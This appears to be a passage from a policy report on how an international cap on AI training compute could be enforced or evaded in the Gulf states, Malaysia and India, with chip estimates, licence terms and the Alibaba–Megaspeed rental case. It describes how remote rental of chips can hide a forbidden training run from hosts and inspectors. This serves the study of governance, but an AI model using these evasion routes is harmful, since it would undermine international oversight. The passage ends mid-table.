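Without American consent, the UAE would have only the chips already in the country. If the cut-off came now, that would mean at most a few tens of thousands of GB300s from the approved sale, plus older chips in other data centres. If all 35,000 approved GB300s were in place, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. By late 2027, the 100,000 chips of the first phase would complete the same run in about two months.

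The government would have to take over the site before OpenAI and Oracle disabled it from abroad. Because the chips are Nvidia's, capable engineers could probably get them working again, and even if many chips were lost, the cluster would last long enough for several runs. It is less certain that Emirati staff could manage so many chips after their foreign colleagues had left, since training Falcon took about a twenty-fifth as many.

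If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, none of this would be an obstacle, because the 35,000 GB300s could reach it in nine hours. If the UAE were outside the agreement, it would certainly be able to exceed the cap, whatever its suppliers did.

Training outside the agreement would risk the UAE's security for a single generation of models, and the political consequences would be far worse than the technical ones. American troops are stationed next to the site, and the country relies on the United States for defence against Iran, which has attacked it this year. Its state funds hold large American investments that Washington could freeze. In the base case, China, its largest trading partner, is also a party to the agreement and would oppose it too. No other large state could replace either the United States or China.

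### Motives

Emirati leaders want to be more than customers. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, told Gulf News that the important question was now who has "the capability to build it, power it". AI is part of the plan for an economy with less oil, and MGX's holdings would lose value if training stopped. Soliman argues that the Gulf is using open models, abundant energy and its own capital to move towards an autonomy that no single foreign power can fully control. The war may have strengthened the desire for autonomy. American bases drew Iranian missile attacks, and a government that doubted American protection would have less to lose by acting alone.

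However, most of what the UAE has built would keep its value under a cap. The agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November with the government, the oil company ADNOC and Mubadala all concern the use of existing models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which the campus could do without training any models itself. If an agreement restricted new chips to states that accept inspection, as several proposals would, the UAE would need to join to fill the other 4 GW.

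The UAE has accepted a similar bargain before. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two ways to make material for a bomb, and it then built the Barakah reactors with South Korean help. G42 cut ties with Huawei when Washington made that a condition of getting chips. But Dubai's history as a transit point for sanctioned goods shows that the country is less strict about foreign rules when traders profit and the state is not a party to the deal. This is partly why BIS keeps an export control officer there.

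The nuclear agreement is an imperfect comparison because in 2009 the UAE gave up a technology that it did not have and would have needed decades to develop. By 2028, it may own a cluster able to exceed most proposed caps on training. The nuclear agreement also lets the UAE ask for new terms if the United States offers another state in the region a better deal, and Abu Dhabi would be unlikely to accept a limit on training that did not bind Saudi Arabia.

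## Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia wants to match the UAE's position in AI, and in late 2025 the US government let the leading AI company in each country buy the same number of advanced chips. The UAE has since gained a standing exemption, while Saudi Arabia still depends on a licence. Qatar has invested mainly in AI abroad, through shares in American companies and a large data centre project in England.

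### Humain's owners and money

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), a Saudi state fund worth about $900 billion, set up Humain in May 2025 to carry out the kingdom's AI plans. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. On 1 November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain for about $2.6 billion in cash plus some of its own AI and computing assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. PIF keeps the other 51%.

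Aramco's cash would pay for only a small part of Humain's plans. Humain wants 3 GW of data centres by 2030. In an interview with Martin (2026), *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said data centres usually cost $11 million to $12 million per megawatt to build. At that rate, 3 GW would cost $33 billion to $36 billion, apparently without the chips. Epoch estimates that the 1 GW Stargate UAE costs $37.9 billion with chips, which implies about $114 billion for 3 GW.

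The state intends to pay for only part of this. Amin wants outsiders to supply 70% of the money, and the investment firm Blackstone has committed $3 billion. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) quotes an adviser who says PIF has told its companies to rely less on the state. Humain therefore signs up customers first, then borrows against their contracts. It also hopes to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

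This way of raising money would fail if the kingdom defied an agreement. Parties to the agreement would forbid their banks and companies to take part, customers would leave, and a New York listing would be impossible. The state would have to fund the project alone, which it could probably afford for one 200 MW site, whose chips cost about $8 billion.

### Announced gigawatts and installed megawatts

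In May 2025 Humain planned to have 1.9 GW of data centre capacity by 2030. It has since raised that target to 3 GW and now aims for 1.7 GW in 2027 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centres of all kinds in early 2026, according to official data, and many of them probably hold ordinary servers.

Construction progress makes the 2027 target doubtful. Humain began building a large campus at Al Sa'ad, in east Riyadh, in March 2026 and promised 1 GW there in 2027, according to Middle East AI News (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October the company was still seeking a contractor for a 100 MW facility at the site. A separate contract for 250 MW has reached the construction stage. At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have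 started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW, and the first part should open in late 2027.

By September Humain was already running Nvidia B300 chips, which use the same processor as the GB300, as well as chips from AMD and Qualcomm, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. In October Humain announced up to 84 MW of further Nvidia equipment, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. About 6,000 B300s are due by the end of 2026, and about 21,000 of the newer Rubin chips should follow from mid-2027.

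The table shows how much computing each stage could do at 35% of rated speed. The estimates assume that Rubin chips and others from the same period do as much computing per megawatt as Epoch expects from the later phases of Stargate UAE.

| Stage | H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 B300s due by end of 2026 | 15,000 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 35,000 GB300s in the US approval | 87,500 | 189 | 1,890 |
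| 84 MW Nvidia plan without the American customer's share | 59,000 | 279 | 2,790 |
| Whole 84 MW Nvidia plan | 170,000 | 97 | 970 |
| 250 MW under construction, full of newer chips | 553,000 | 30 | 300 |
| 1 GW promised at Al Sa'ad, full of newer chips | 2,210,000 | 8 | 75 |

Only the last two rows would interest a frontier developer, and no one has publicly announced enough chips to fill either site. Even 3 GW in 2030 would be a small share of the world's capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 370 GW worldwide by 2031, so Humain's original aim of handling 7% of the world's AI work by 2030 looks far out of reach.

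### Who would control the chips

Humain's projects differ in how much control they give foreign companies. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a Georgetown University study of the Gulf deals, reports that Amazon is to run the cloud systems in a joint "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion, using its own servers. Humain is to own and operate the separate Nvidia clusters. At Oxagon, DataVolt will own and run the site, while the Dutch cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW for its own customers.

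The Nvidia clusters matter most to an agreement because the Saudi government could use them for a forbidden run without seizing anything. The kingdom's most usable chips may be the few tens of thousands that its own company already runs. Abu Dhabi will have far more hardware at Stargate UAE, but American companies will control access to it.

### A licence and a standing status

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. The department did not publish the details. Shortly before the approval, Chavez expected such licences to exclude Chinese technology and personnel, require activity logs and give American officials the right to inspect. Those conditions would make a training run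 harder to hide, at least until the host expelled the inspectors.

A licence covers a particular buyer and quantity. If "equivalent" means equal computing speed, the whole 84 MW plan comes to about 68,000 GB300s, nearly twice what Humain may buy. Unless the American customer's share came under a separate licence, Humain would have to apply again, and officials could refuse or add conditions. They can also revoke the licence for a single product or user. June Park, the political economist who commented on the Emirati rule, told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi licence "may be ephemeral".

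The UAE's status is part of the export regulations, so to withdraw it, BIS would have to change a published rule and openly downgrade a partner government. Until then, Emirati ministries can order chips without asking for permission, whereas the Saudi government has to show the US government each large purchase in advance.

The gap is smaller for the companies themselves, since G42's own exemption runs only to April 2027. BIS can also change its rules quickly, as it did in November, but revoking a licence or ending an exemption does not remove chips that have already arrived.

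Park attributes the difference partly to defence ties and compliance. Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, a lesser partnership than the UAE's, and it is unclear whether Humain has an arrangement like the UAE's with a resident American export officer. Saudi Arabia also signed its AI memorandum six months after the UAE signed its framework. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. If that succeeded, Saudi Arabia would get more chips and the United States would have more leverage over the company that owns them.

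### What Humain has trained

Humain's model family, ALLaM, works mainly in Arabic. Amin says the company used about 4,000 chips to create it, and that the two constraints on building a frontier model are scientists and computing power. He does not claim that anyone in the Middle East has built one.

The company's most ambitious model came from China. HUMAIN (2026) describes humain-m3, which has 428 billion weights, as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax", a Chinese developer. MiniMax started from its own M3 model and trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. If every weight had worked on every token, a trillion tokens would have taken:

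6 × 4.28 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The true figure is probably several times lower, because humain-m3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The project shows that Humain can pay for a large model, but it provides little evidence about whether Saudi engineers could train one after foreign partners had left.

In November Amin promised that the world's largest open model, with 3 trillion weights, would be available on Saudi infrastructure by 15 December, according to Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. He called HUMAIN "completely independent, resilient and sovereign", but the chips it uses are American. Hosting a model that someone else trained also takes far less hardware and skill than training it.

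Amin told Martin that open models guarantee the kingdom's independence in the short term. That strategy depends on developers in other countries continuing to publish them. If an agreement stopped the training or release of stronger models, Humain could keep the ones it had but would have to train any better ones itself. A government that thought it needed the next generation would have a new motive to stay outside the agreement.

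### What Huawei could replace

Huawei has operated a cloud region in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. It could keep government records and business software running if American cloud companies left, and it could run open models that are already trained on modest numbers of chips. It could not replace Nvidia for a frontier-scale training run, because it cannot make enough training chips even for China. The cloud region is also not evidence that Huawei has a large training cluster there.

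In the base case, China is also a party to the agreement, so Huawei would have to leave along with the Americans. If China stayed outside, it could offer Saudi Arabia a few systems and engineers. But if the American licence excludes Chinese technology, as Chavez expected, accepting them would put the Saudi supply of better chips at risk. Saudi Arabia would have to decide before it knew how many Ascends Huawei could deliver.

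### Qatar's investments

Qatar invests in AI through its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which holds a stake of less than 5% in Anthropic. In December 2025, QIA's AI subsidiary, Qai, formed a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment company Brookfield. The partners plan to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and look for projects in selected foreign markets, according to Castanet's *Brookfield signs AI deal with Qatari company Qai*.

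The venture will put its first £2.5 billion (about $3.4 billion) for a British site into a data centre at the Drax power station in Yorkshire. The station already has a grid connection, which avoids a wait that can last into the 2030s, according to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026). The partners hope to run about 100 MW from early 2028 and up to 500 MW by 2031, according to LBC's *Drax and Brookfield strike investment deal of up to £20bn*. If filled with newer chips, the first phase could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 75 days.

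But Drax is in Britain. If Britain joined the agreement, its inspectors could enter the site, and Qatar's share of the large cluster there would not entitle it to carry out a forbidden training run.

### Whether the money binds these states or frees them

Saudi Arabia's holdings are larger. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February, before xAI merged with SpaceX, and PIF has disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. That stake is worth more than three times the price of the chips for a 200 MW site.

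Such holdings give Gulf governments a reason to oppose a low cap before an agreement is reached, but they would also make an agreement costly to defy. The United States could freeze them, as Western governments froze Russian reserves in 2022, and the owner would lose access to far more money than it had spent on the forbidden run.

The investments also give these governments some influence over the terms of an agreement. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, by Joseph Farsakh, puts the three Gulf states' commitments to US-linked technology investments at roughly $2.5 trillion. He expects them to seek more autonomy after a war they did not start, though he doubts this will redirect their technology spending. Their influence is greatest when AI companies need new money. Selling existing shares would only transfer them to another investor, and companies would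 need less cash once a cap stopped them from training larger models. Gulf governments could therefore bargain better over chips and inspections before signing an agreement than after the cap took effect.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar could also use money to get round an agreement. Amin plans a venture fund of perhaps more than $10 billion that will back only companies that use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. If a cap blocked a start-up's plans, such a fund could pay it to move its researchers to Riyadh. Saudi Arabia could also finance a training run in another outside state and keep the risk off its own territory. The funding ban in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would not bind the fund of a state that had not signed. Parties could still forbid their own companies and citizens to accept the money, and whoever did the training would still have to get the chips.

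### What either state could host by 2028

With supplier consent, Saudi Arabia could probably host a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2025 record, during 2028. The 250 MW site would need about a month if it were full of new chips, and American or European tenants could bring the engineers. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take that site ten months. Without a cap, a run of the size expected for early 2028 would occupy even the promised gigawatt at Al Sa'ad for more than a year. Saudi Arabia could therefore plausibly host runs that violate a cap freezing the frontier, but it is unlikely to host the leading run if there is no cap.

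Without consent, the size of a possible training run depends largely on when the suppliers leave. The 6,000 B300s due this year could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days, but they would need three years to match the 2025 record. If all the chips in the Nvidia plan had arrived by 2028, Humain's own share could match that record in about nine months, not counting time lost to failures. Taking the American customer's chips as well would cut the time to about three months. Humain has not shown that it can run even the smaller cluster as one machine without help, so a run of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP is more realistic.

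Qatar could host a large run by the end of 2028 only if it began soon and obtained American chips. At Epoch's cost for Stargate UAE, the $16.6 billion left in the Brookfield venture after Drax would buy roughly 440 MW, chips included. But the approval of late 2025 covered no Qatari company, and Iranian strikes on the Ras Laffan gas complex this year halted production of Qatar's main export. Its best-documented cluster would be in Yorkshire, and after a cut-off Qatar would have little to train on at home.

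## Malaysia and its neighbours

Malaysia's government has approved sites for other companies' data centres, many of them in Johor, the southern state next to Singapore. It has not built a national AI company on the scale of G42 or Humain. Its ministers promise to obey American export rules, but The New York Times reported in late 2026 that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had been using restricted Nvidia chips in Johor. Malaysia could therefore become a haven for AI training outside an agreement even if its government never decides to make it one.

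### How much capacity there is, and who owns it

As of November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, counts 12.3 GW of planned capacity with a secured electricity supply. The 200 MW yardstick site would use 1.6% of that.

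Most of the 12.3 GW does not exist yet. Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, cites an estimate that South-East Asia plans about 6 GW, four times what it runs now, with Malaysia in the lead. That implies the region's operating data centres, including those with ordinary servers, total roughly 1.5 GW. The regional estimate is about half of Kenanga's figure for Malaysia alone, perhaps because companies reserve power for buildings they may never finish. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, plans to bill operators for reserved power that they don't use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

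A national task force had approved 27 data centre projects in Malaysia by July 2026, 16 of them in Johor. Only one was running, and the rest were still being built, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). Even the government is unsure how much of the country's capacity trains AI models, and it is only now preparing to make operators declare the chips they import. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, says the country dominates the region's working AI capacity.

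American companies are the largest customers. Kenanga says that Google, Amazon and Microsoft provide most of the work for the Malaysian builders it follows. DayOne, a Singapore company that leases data centres to big technology firms, has its largest market in Johor and has raised RM30 billion (about $7.3 billion) to expand there, according to Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*. Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs, and the Malaysian company YTL Power also have sites in the state.

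Some data centres in Johor have Chinese owners. ZDATA is building an RM8 billion AI data centre at Gelang Patah and planned to open the first part by the end of March (Kamel, 2026, *ZDATA's RM8 Billion Johor AI Data Centre*). Alibaba's cloud business has three data centres in the state. But American licence rules also cover the overseas operations of companies with a Chinese parent. Such an owner might be unable to fill a Johor building with Nvidia's newest systems, so it had a reason to rent chips from someone else.

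### Power, water and local approval

Data centres could account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035, according to a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026). For now, the main delay is in connecting sites to the grid. The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit 'time to power' bottleneck* cites industry guidance that Johor rejected up to 30% of new applications in 2025. The reasons included mismatched timetables and confusion over who was responsible for the substations.

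Johor has also banned two categories of data centre that need as much as 50 million litres of water a day, and new projects must show where their electricity will come from. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes protests over one Johor complex as the first of their kind in the country. These restrictions affect how quickly companies can add capacity, but they would not stop a forbidden training run in a data centre that already has permits and power.

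### How Chinese companies rent chips

In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said it was examining reports that a Chinese company had trained large language models in the country on servers with Nvidia chips, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. Later that year The Wall Street Journal described a similar case in Indonesia, where INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly also trained their own language models in rented South-East Asian data centres.

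The best-documented case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that also appears in the smuggling estimates, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. People familiar with the arrangement told The New York Times that Alibaba first promised to become a customer, and that Megaspeed used the promise to raise money from investors, bought Nvidia chips and placed them in data centres such as YTL's in Johor (*New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*). Alibaba and its own customers then used the chips from abroad, they said.

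YTL calls the allegations "completely untrue" and says it supplies space, power, cooling and connections, according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. However, company records support the financial side of the allegations. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found that Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment in June 2024 to Apex, a Singapore firm that Alibaba owns. Apex would have a claim on the machines if Speedmatrix broke certain obligations.

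Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Apex appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. The total combines contracts, deposits and loans, so it may count some money more than once.

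The table estimates what the hardware in these cases could do as a single cluster running at 35% of its rated speed. It assumes GB300s fill the two data centre spaces, and converts Megaspeed's reported purchases of more than $4 billion into H100-equivalents at $31,000 each.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's rented chips in Indonesia | 5,800 | 57 | 2,900 |
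| 18 MW that Speedmatrix leased from DayOne | 22,500 | 15 | 735 |
| 68.4 MW that Bridge once set aside for Megaspeed | 85,500 | 4 | 193 |
| Megaspeed's purchases, at $4 billion | 129,000 | 3 | 128 |

Only the last two rows come near the scale of the largest run of 2025, and both overstate what Megaspeed could use at one site. Its chips were spread over several places, and Bridge told lenders in February that it had given the 68.4 MW to another company, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne is ending the 18 MW lease because the United States has put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist. But INF Tech's chips could have passed 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ban threshold, in six days.

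### Why the host may not know who is training

A customer can train a model on rented chips without visiting the data centre. Its engineers upload their code and data, and software at the data centre assigns the work to the chips. When the run ends, the engineers download the weights, while the chips stay in the host state. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send a model with a trillion weights abroad in under half an hour. Alibaba's data reportedly travelled by fibre from Malaysia to Singapore and then through undersea cables to China.

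Nobody in the host state has to know what a data centre's customer is doing. A company like YTL that rents out space can measure the electricity and heat but may never deal with the person using the chips. The cloud company that runs the chips knows how many each account uses, but the account may belong to a reseller. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, says that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the trade ministry told The Star it did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China.

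Inspections designed to catch smugglers do not solve this problem, because counting chips shows only that they are still in the building, which is where they are supposed to be in a rental arrangement. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that American officials, the Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and that the checks had found no illegal transfers.

Electricity records help a little more. They could show that an operator has imported far more chips than it is running, but Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. How much the records help also depends on the size of the cap. A 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 150 MW, a tenth of the capacity now running in the region, and Malaysian officials would know which building was drawing it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 3 MW, a sixth of Speedmatrix's lease from DayOne.

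### What Malaysian law covers

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must give at least 30 days' notice if the item is not already on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, according to Profit's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). A week or so earlier, the United States had threatened Malaysia with a 25% tariff, and higher rates for goods other countries sent through it.

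The permit rule controls the movement of chips, so it does not cover a customer abroad who uses a chip that stays in Johor. When reporters asked about Speedmatrix on 12 November 2026, Johari said that if the company was buying chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

Malaysia's government wants a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of controlled chips they import. The Digital Ministry expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. The disclosure duty would cover only chips under American export controls, so operators would not have to declare Huawei's Ascends. To be much use to an agreement, the law would also need to make operators disclose their customers. Johari says his ministry will collect customer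 information, but Tan thinks the ministry first needs a confidential way for operators to report it.

### What American rules add

Unlike the Malaysian permits, the American rule of November 2026 covers remote customers from embargoed states, which include Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. An exporter must find out whether a foreign data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, officials will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre operator therefore has a reason to question its tenants, because it could lose its next shipment if it knows too little about them.

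Under the rule, officials add up the computing power of data centres that a network links into one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers customers from elsewhere who train models for Chinese companies. Computing used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users is exempt, but the operator must file a report.

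American officials also claim that some of the earlier rentals were illegal. They argue that older rules already required a licence for chips supplied for a Chinese company, including a company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable. Before the new rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business, just below that threshold.

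Congress could settle the legal question by giving officials explicit power over remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate has not passed its own version. A weaker bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). A company that earns most of its revenue from one such customer would have little reason to report it.

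The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements or a worse status under American export controls. The parties to an agreement could use the same method against an outside state that let tenants train any model they liked, without needing that state's consent.

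### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam

Singapore matters more for the companies based there than for the chips it hosts. DayOne and Megaspeed have their headquarters there, but their largest known projects are in Malaysia. For more than two years, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence, and Chinese firms rented computing power there, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. If Singapore joined an agreement and Malaysia did not, Singapore could still order companies based in the city to refuse work in Johor that the agreement forbids.

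Indonesia and Thailand are less able than Malaysia to host a large training run. CIMB expects the American restrictions to hurt Malaysia more than any of its neighbours because it leads the region in AI capacity, both operating and under construction. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia are enough for a run that breaks a low cap, but far too few for a frontier-scale run. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Indonesia and Thailand, and the United States has blacklisted the Thai one.

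Vietnam appears in the evidence mainly as a route for chips on their way to China, including some of the shipments that C4ADS traced. Its trade deal with Washington contains a provision on goods shipped through Vietnam from other countries. The November rule did not add Vietnam to the licence list, and nothing in these cases suggests that a Chinese developer has trained a large model there.

### Defiance or ignorance

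Malaysia's government would gain little by defying an agreement. If it wanted a large training run of its own, it would probably have to seize chips from American cloud companies. DayOne plans to train more than 1,000 engineers in Johor, but they will learn to manage power, cooling and safety, which is only part of the work a training run needs.

Malaysia is also a large exporter, and record exports, driven by demand for AI-related products, helped its economy grow by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Restrictions on those exports would be a much stronger threat than a ban on new chips alone. CIMB's worst case, six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of construction, would reduce growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

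The more likely danger is a tenant whom the government does not know about or has not tried to identify. In the base case China is a party to the agreement, so Beijing would have to stop Alibaba from training a forbidden model in Johor just as it would at home. The remaining risk comes from tenants who hide their owners behind a chain of resellers and tenants from other states outside the agreement. A start-up with Gulf money, for example, could rent chips in Malaysia and keep its staff in Riyadh. If China stayed outside the agreement, Johor could become an extension of Chinese computing capacity, but only while the cloud companies could get and keep American chips.

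A tenant could also divide its work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the total. Scattered chips would suit post-training much better than pre-training a large model. To detect such a run, someone would have to combine the records of many operators, and Malaysia does not yet have those records.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is unable to find out who uses its data centres or chooses not to. Malaysia earns money from data centres regardless of who rents the chips. On 12 November, Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. By 25 November, after the American rule and the blacklisting, Malaysia had promised to tell data centre operators not to serve the blacklisted companies, and its second finance minister said, "We will comply." Supplier states could probably get Malaysia's help against a forbidden training run within weeks, but they would first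 have to find out about it.

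## India

Like Malaysia, India rents much of its data centre space to foreign cloud companies. But India also has nuclear weapons, a long record of staying out of treaties it considers unequal, and business groups rich enough to buy a large cluster themselves.

### Working and promised data centres

India had nearly 1.8 GW of working data centres in mid-2026, up from about 375 MW in 2020, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Business Standard's *Nexus bets AI's biggest winners will be built beneath the chatbots* gives a reported count of fewer than 60,000 GPUs in the whole country. Even if all of them were GB300s, they would draw only about 120 MW, so most of the data-centre capacity must be running ordinary servers.

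Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* counts over $300 billion of company commitments in the past year. At Epoch's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 8 GW, including chips. But Cushman & Wakefield's *India Data Center Market Overview* (2026) counts only nearly 3.9 GW under construction or planned. Goel's *India's AI data centres may deploy up to 700,000 GPUs* reports an investment bank's lower estimate of just over 3 GW, with nearly 1 GW of it for AI. Much of the $300 billion is therefore not yet tied to an identifiable building.

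American companies will control several of the largest sites. Google is building a $15 billion AI hub at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, Microsoft opened a large data centre in Hyderabad in August, and Amazon is expanding in Hyderabad and Mumbai.

In other projects, an Indian company provides the data centre and an American company uses it. The conglomerate Reliance Industries agreed in June to build a 168 MW data centre for Meta at Jamnagar, Gujarat, within two years (Business Standard, *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre*). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, lists several projects, including a 1 GW site that Tata Consultancy Services plans with OpenAI.

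The main site under Indian control is Reliance's own, also at Jamnagar. Ambani told shareholders this year that its first 120 MW would open by the end of 2026 (Business Standard's *Reliance Intelligence bets big on AI with Jamnagar compute platform*). Reliance had already begun bringing a first batch of GB300s into service (Financial Express' *Ambani lays out sovereign AI, satellite playbook*), but the 120 MW still count as announced capacity.

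### The government's chip pool

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, lets start-ups, universities and public bodies rent AI chips at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour. The pool had more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, and officials were aiming for 100,000 by the end of the year. Private companies, not the state, buy and own the chips, and the government pays part of the customer's bill, according to The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026).

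Customers want far fewer chips than the pool contains. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) cites Rhodium's finding that nearly 80% of the GPUs sit unused. By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If all the chips were H100s running at 35% of their rated speed, that would come to:

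9.3 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

All 237 projects together would use about a fortieth as much compute as the largest published training run as of 2025. The pool could do all the projects' work in less than nine days.

The owners of the idle chips are looking for other customers, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that they are likely to sell capacity to foreign companies. In October, Rhodium warned that Chinese developers would want to rent spare Indian capacity while a gap in American export rules allowed it. The November rule closed much of that gap, but it does not cover tenants from the Gulf, for example. If India stayed outside the agreement, it could then have the same trouble with unidentified tenants as Malaysia.

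The government has also ordered one AI system of its own, rated at 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the system has the computing power of about 1,100 H100s.

The government's IndiaAI Mission has a total budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years, or about $1.1 billion, which is a seventh of what the chips for the 200 MW yardstick site would cost. Spending has been lower than planned. The government set aside 2,000 crore rupees for the year to March 2026, cut that to 800 crore, and budgeted 1,000 crore for the following year. Reliance, by contrast, has pledged $110 billion over seven years.

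### What the largest clusters could train

Reliance says its first batch of GB300s is equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s for running finished models, and expects the full first phase to exceed 200,000. Those figures probably overstate the site's training capacity. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 120 MW can power about 60,000 GB300s, or 150,000 H100-equivalents for training.

The table compares the main Indian clusters, each at 35% of its rated speed. It counts every chip in the government pool as one H100 and assumes that GB300s fill both Jamnagar sites. It assumes newer chips for the 1 GW site, as in the estimate for Saudi Arabia.

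| Hardware | Who decides what runs | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
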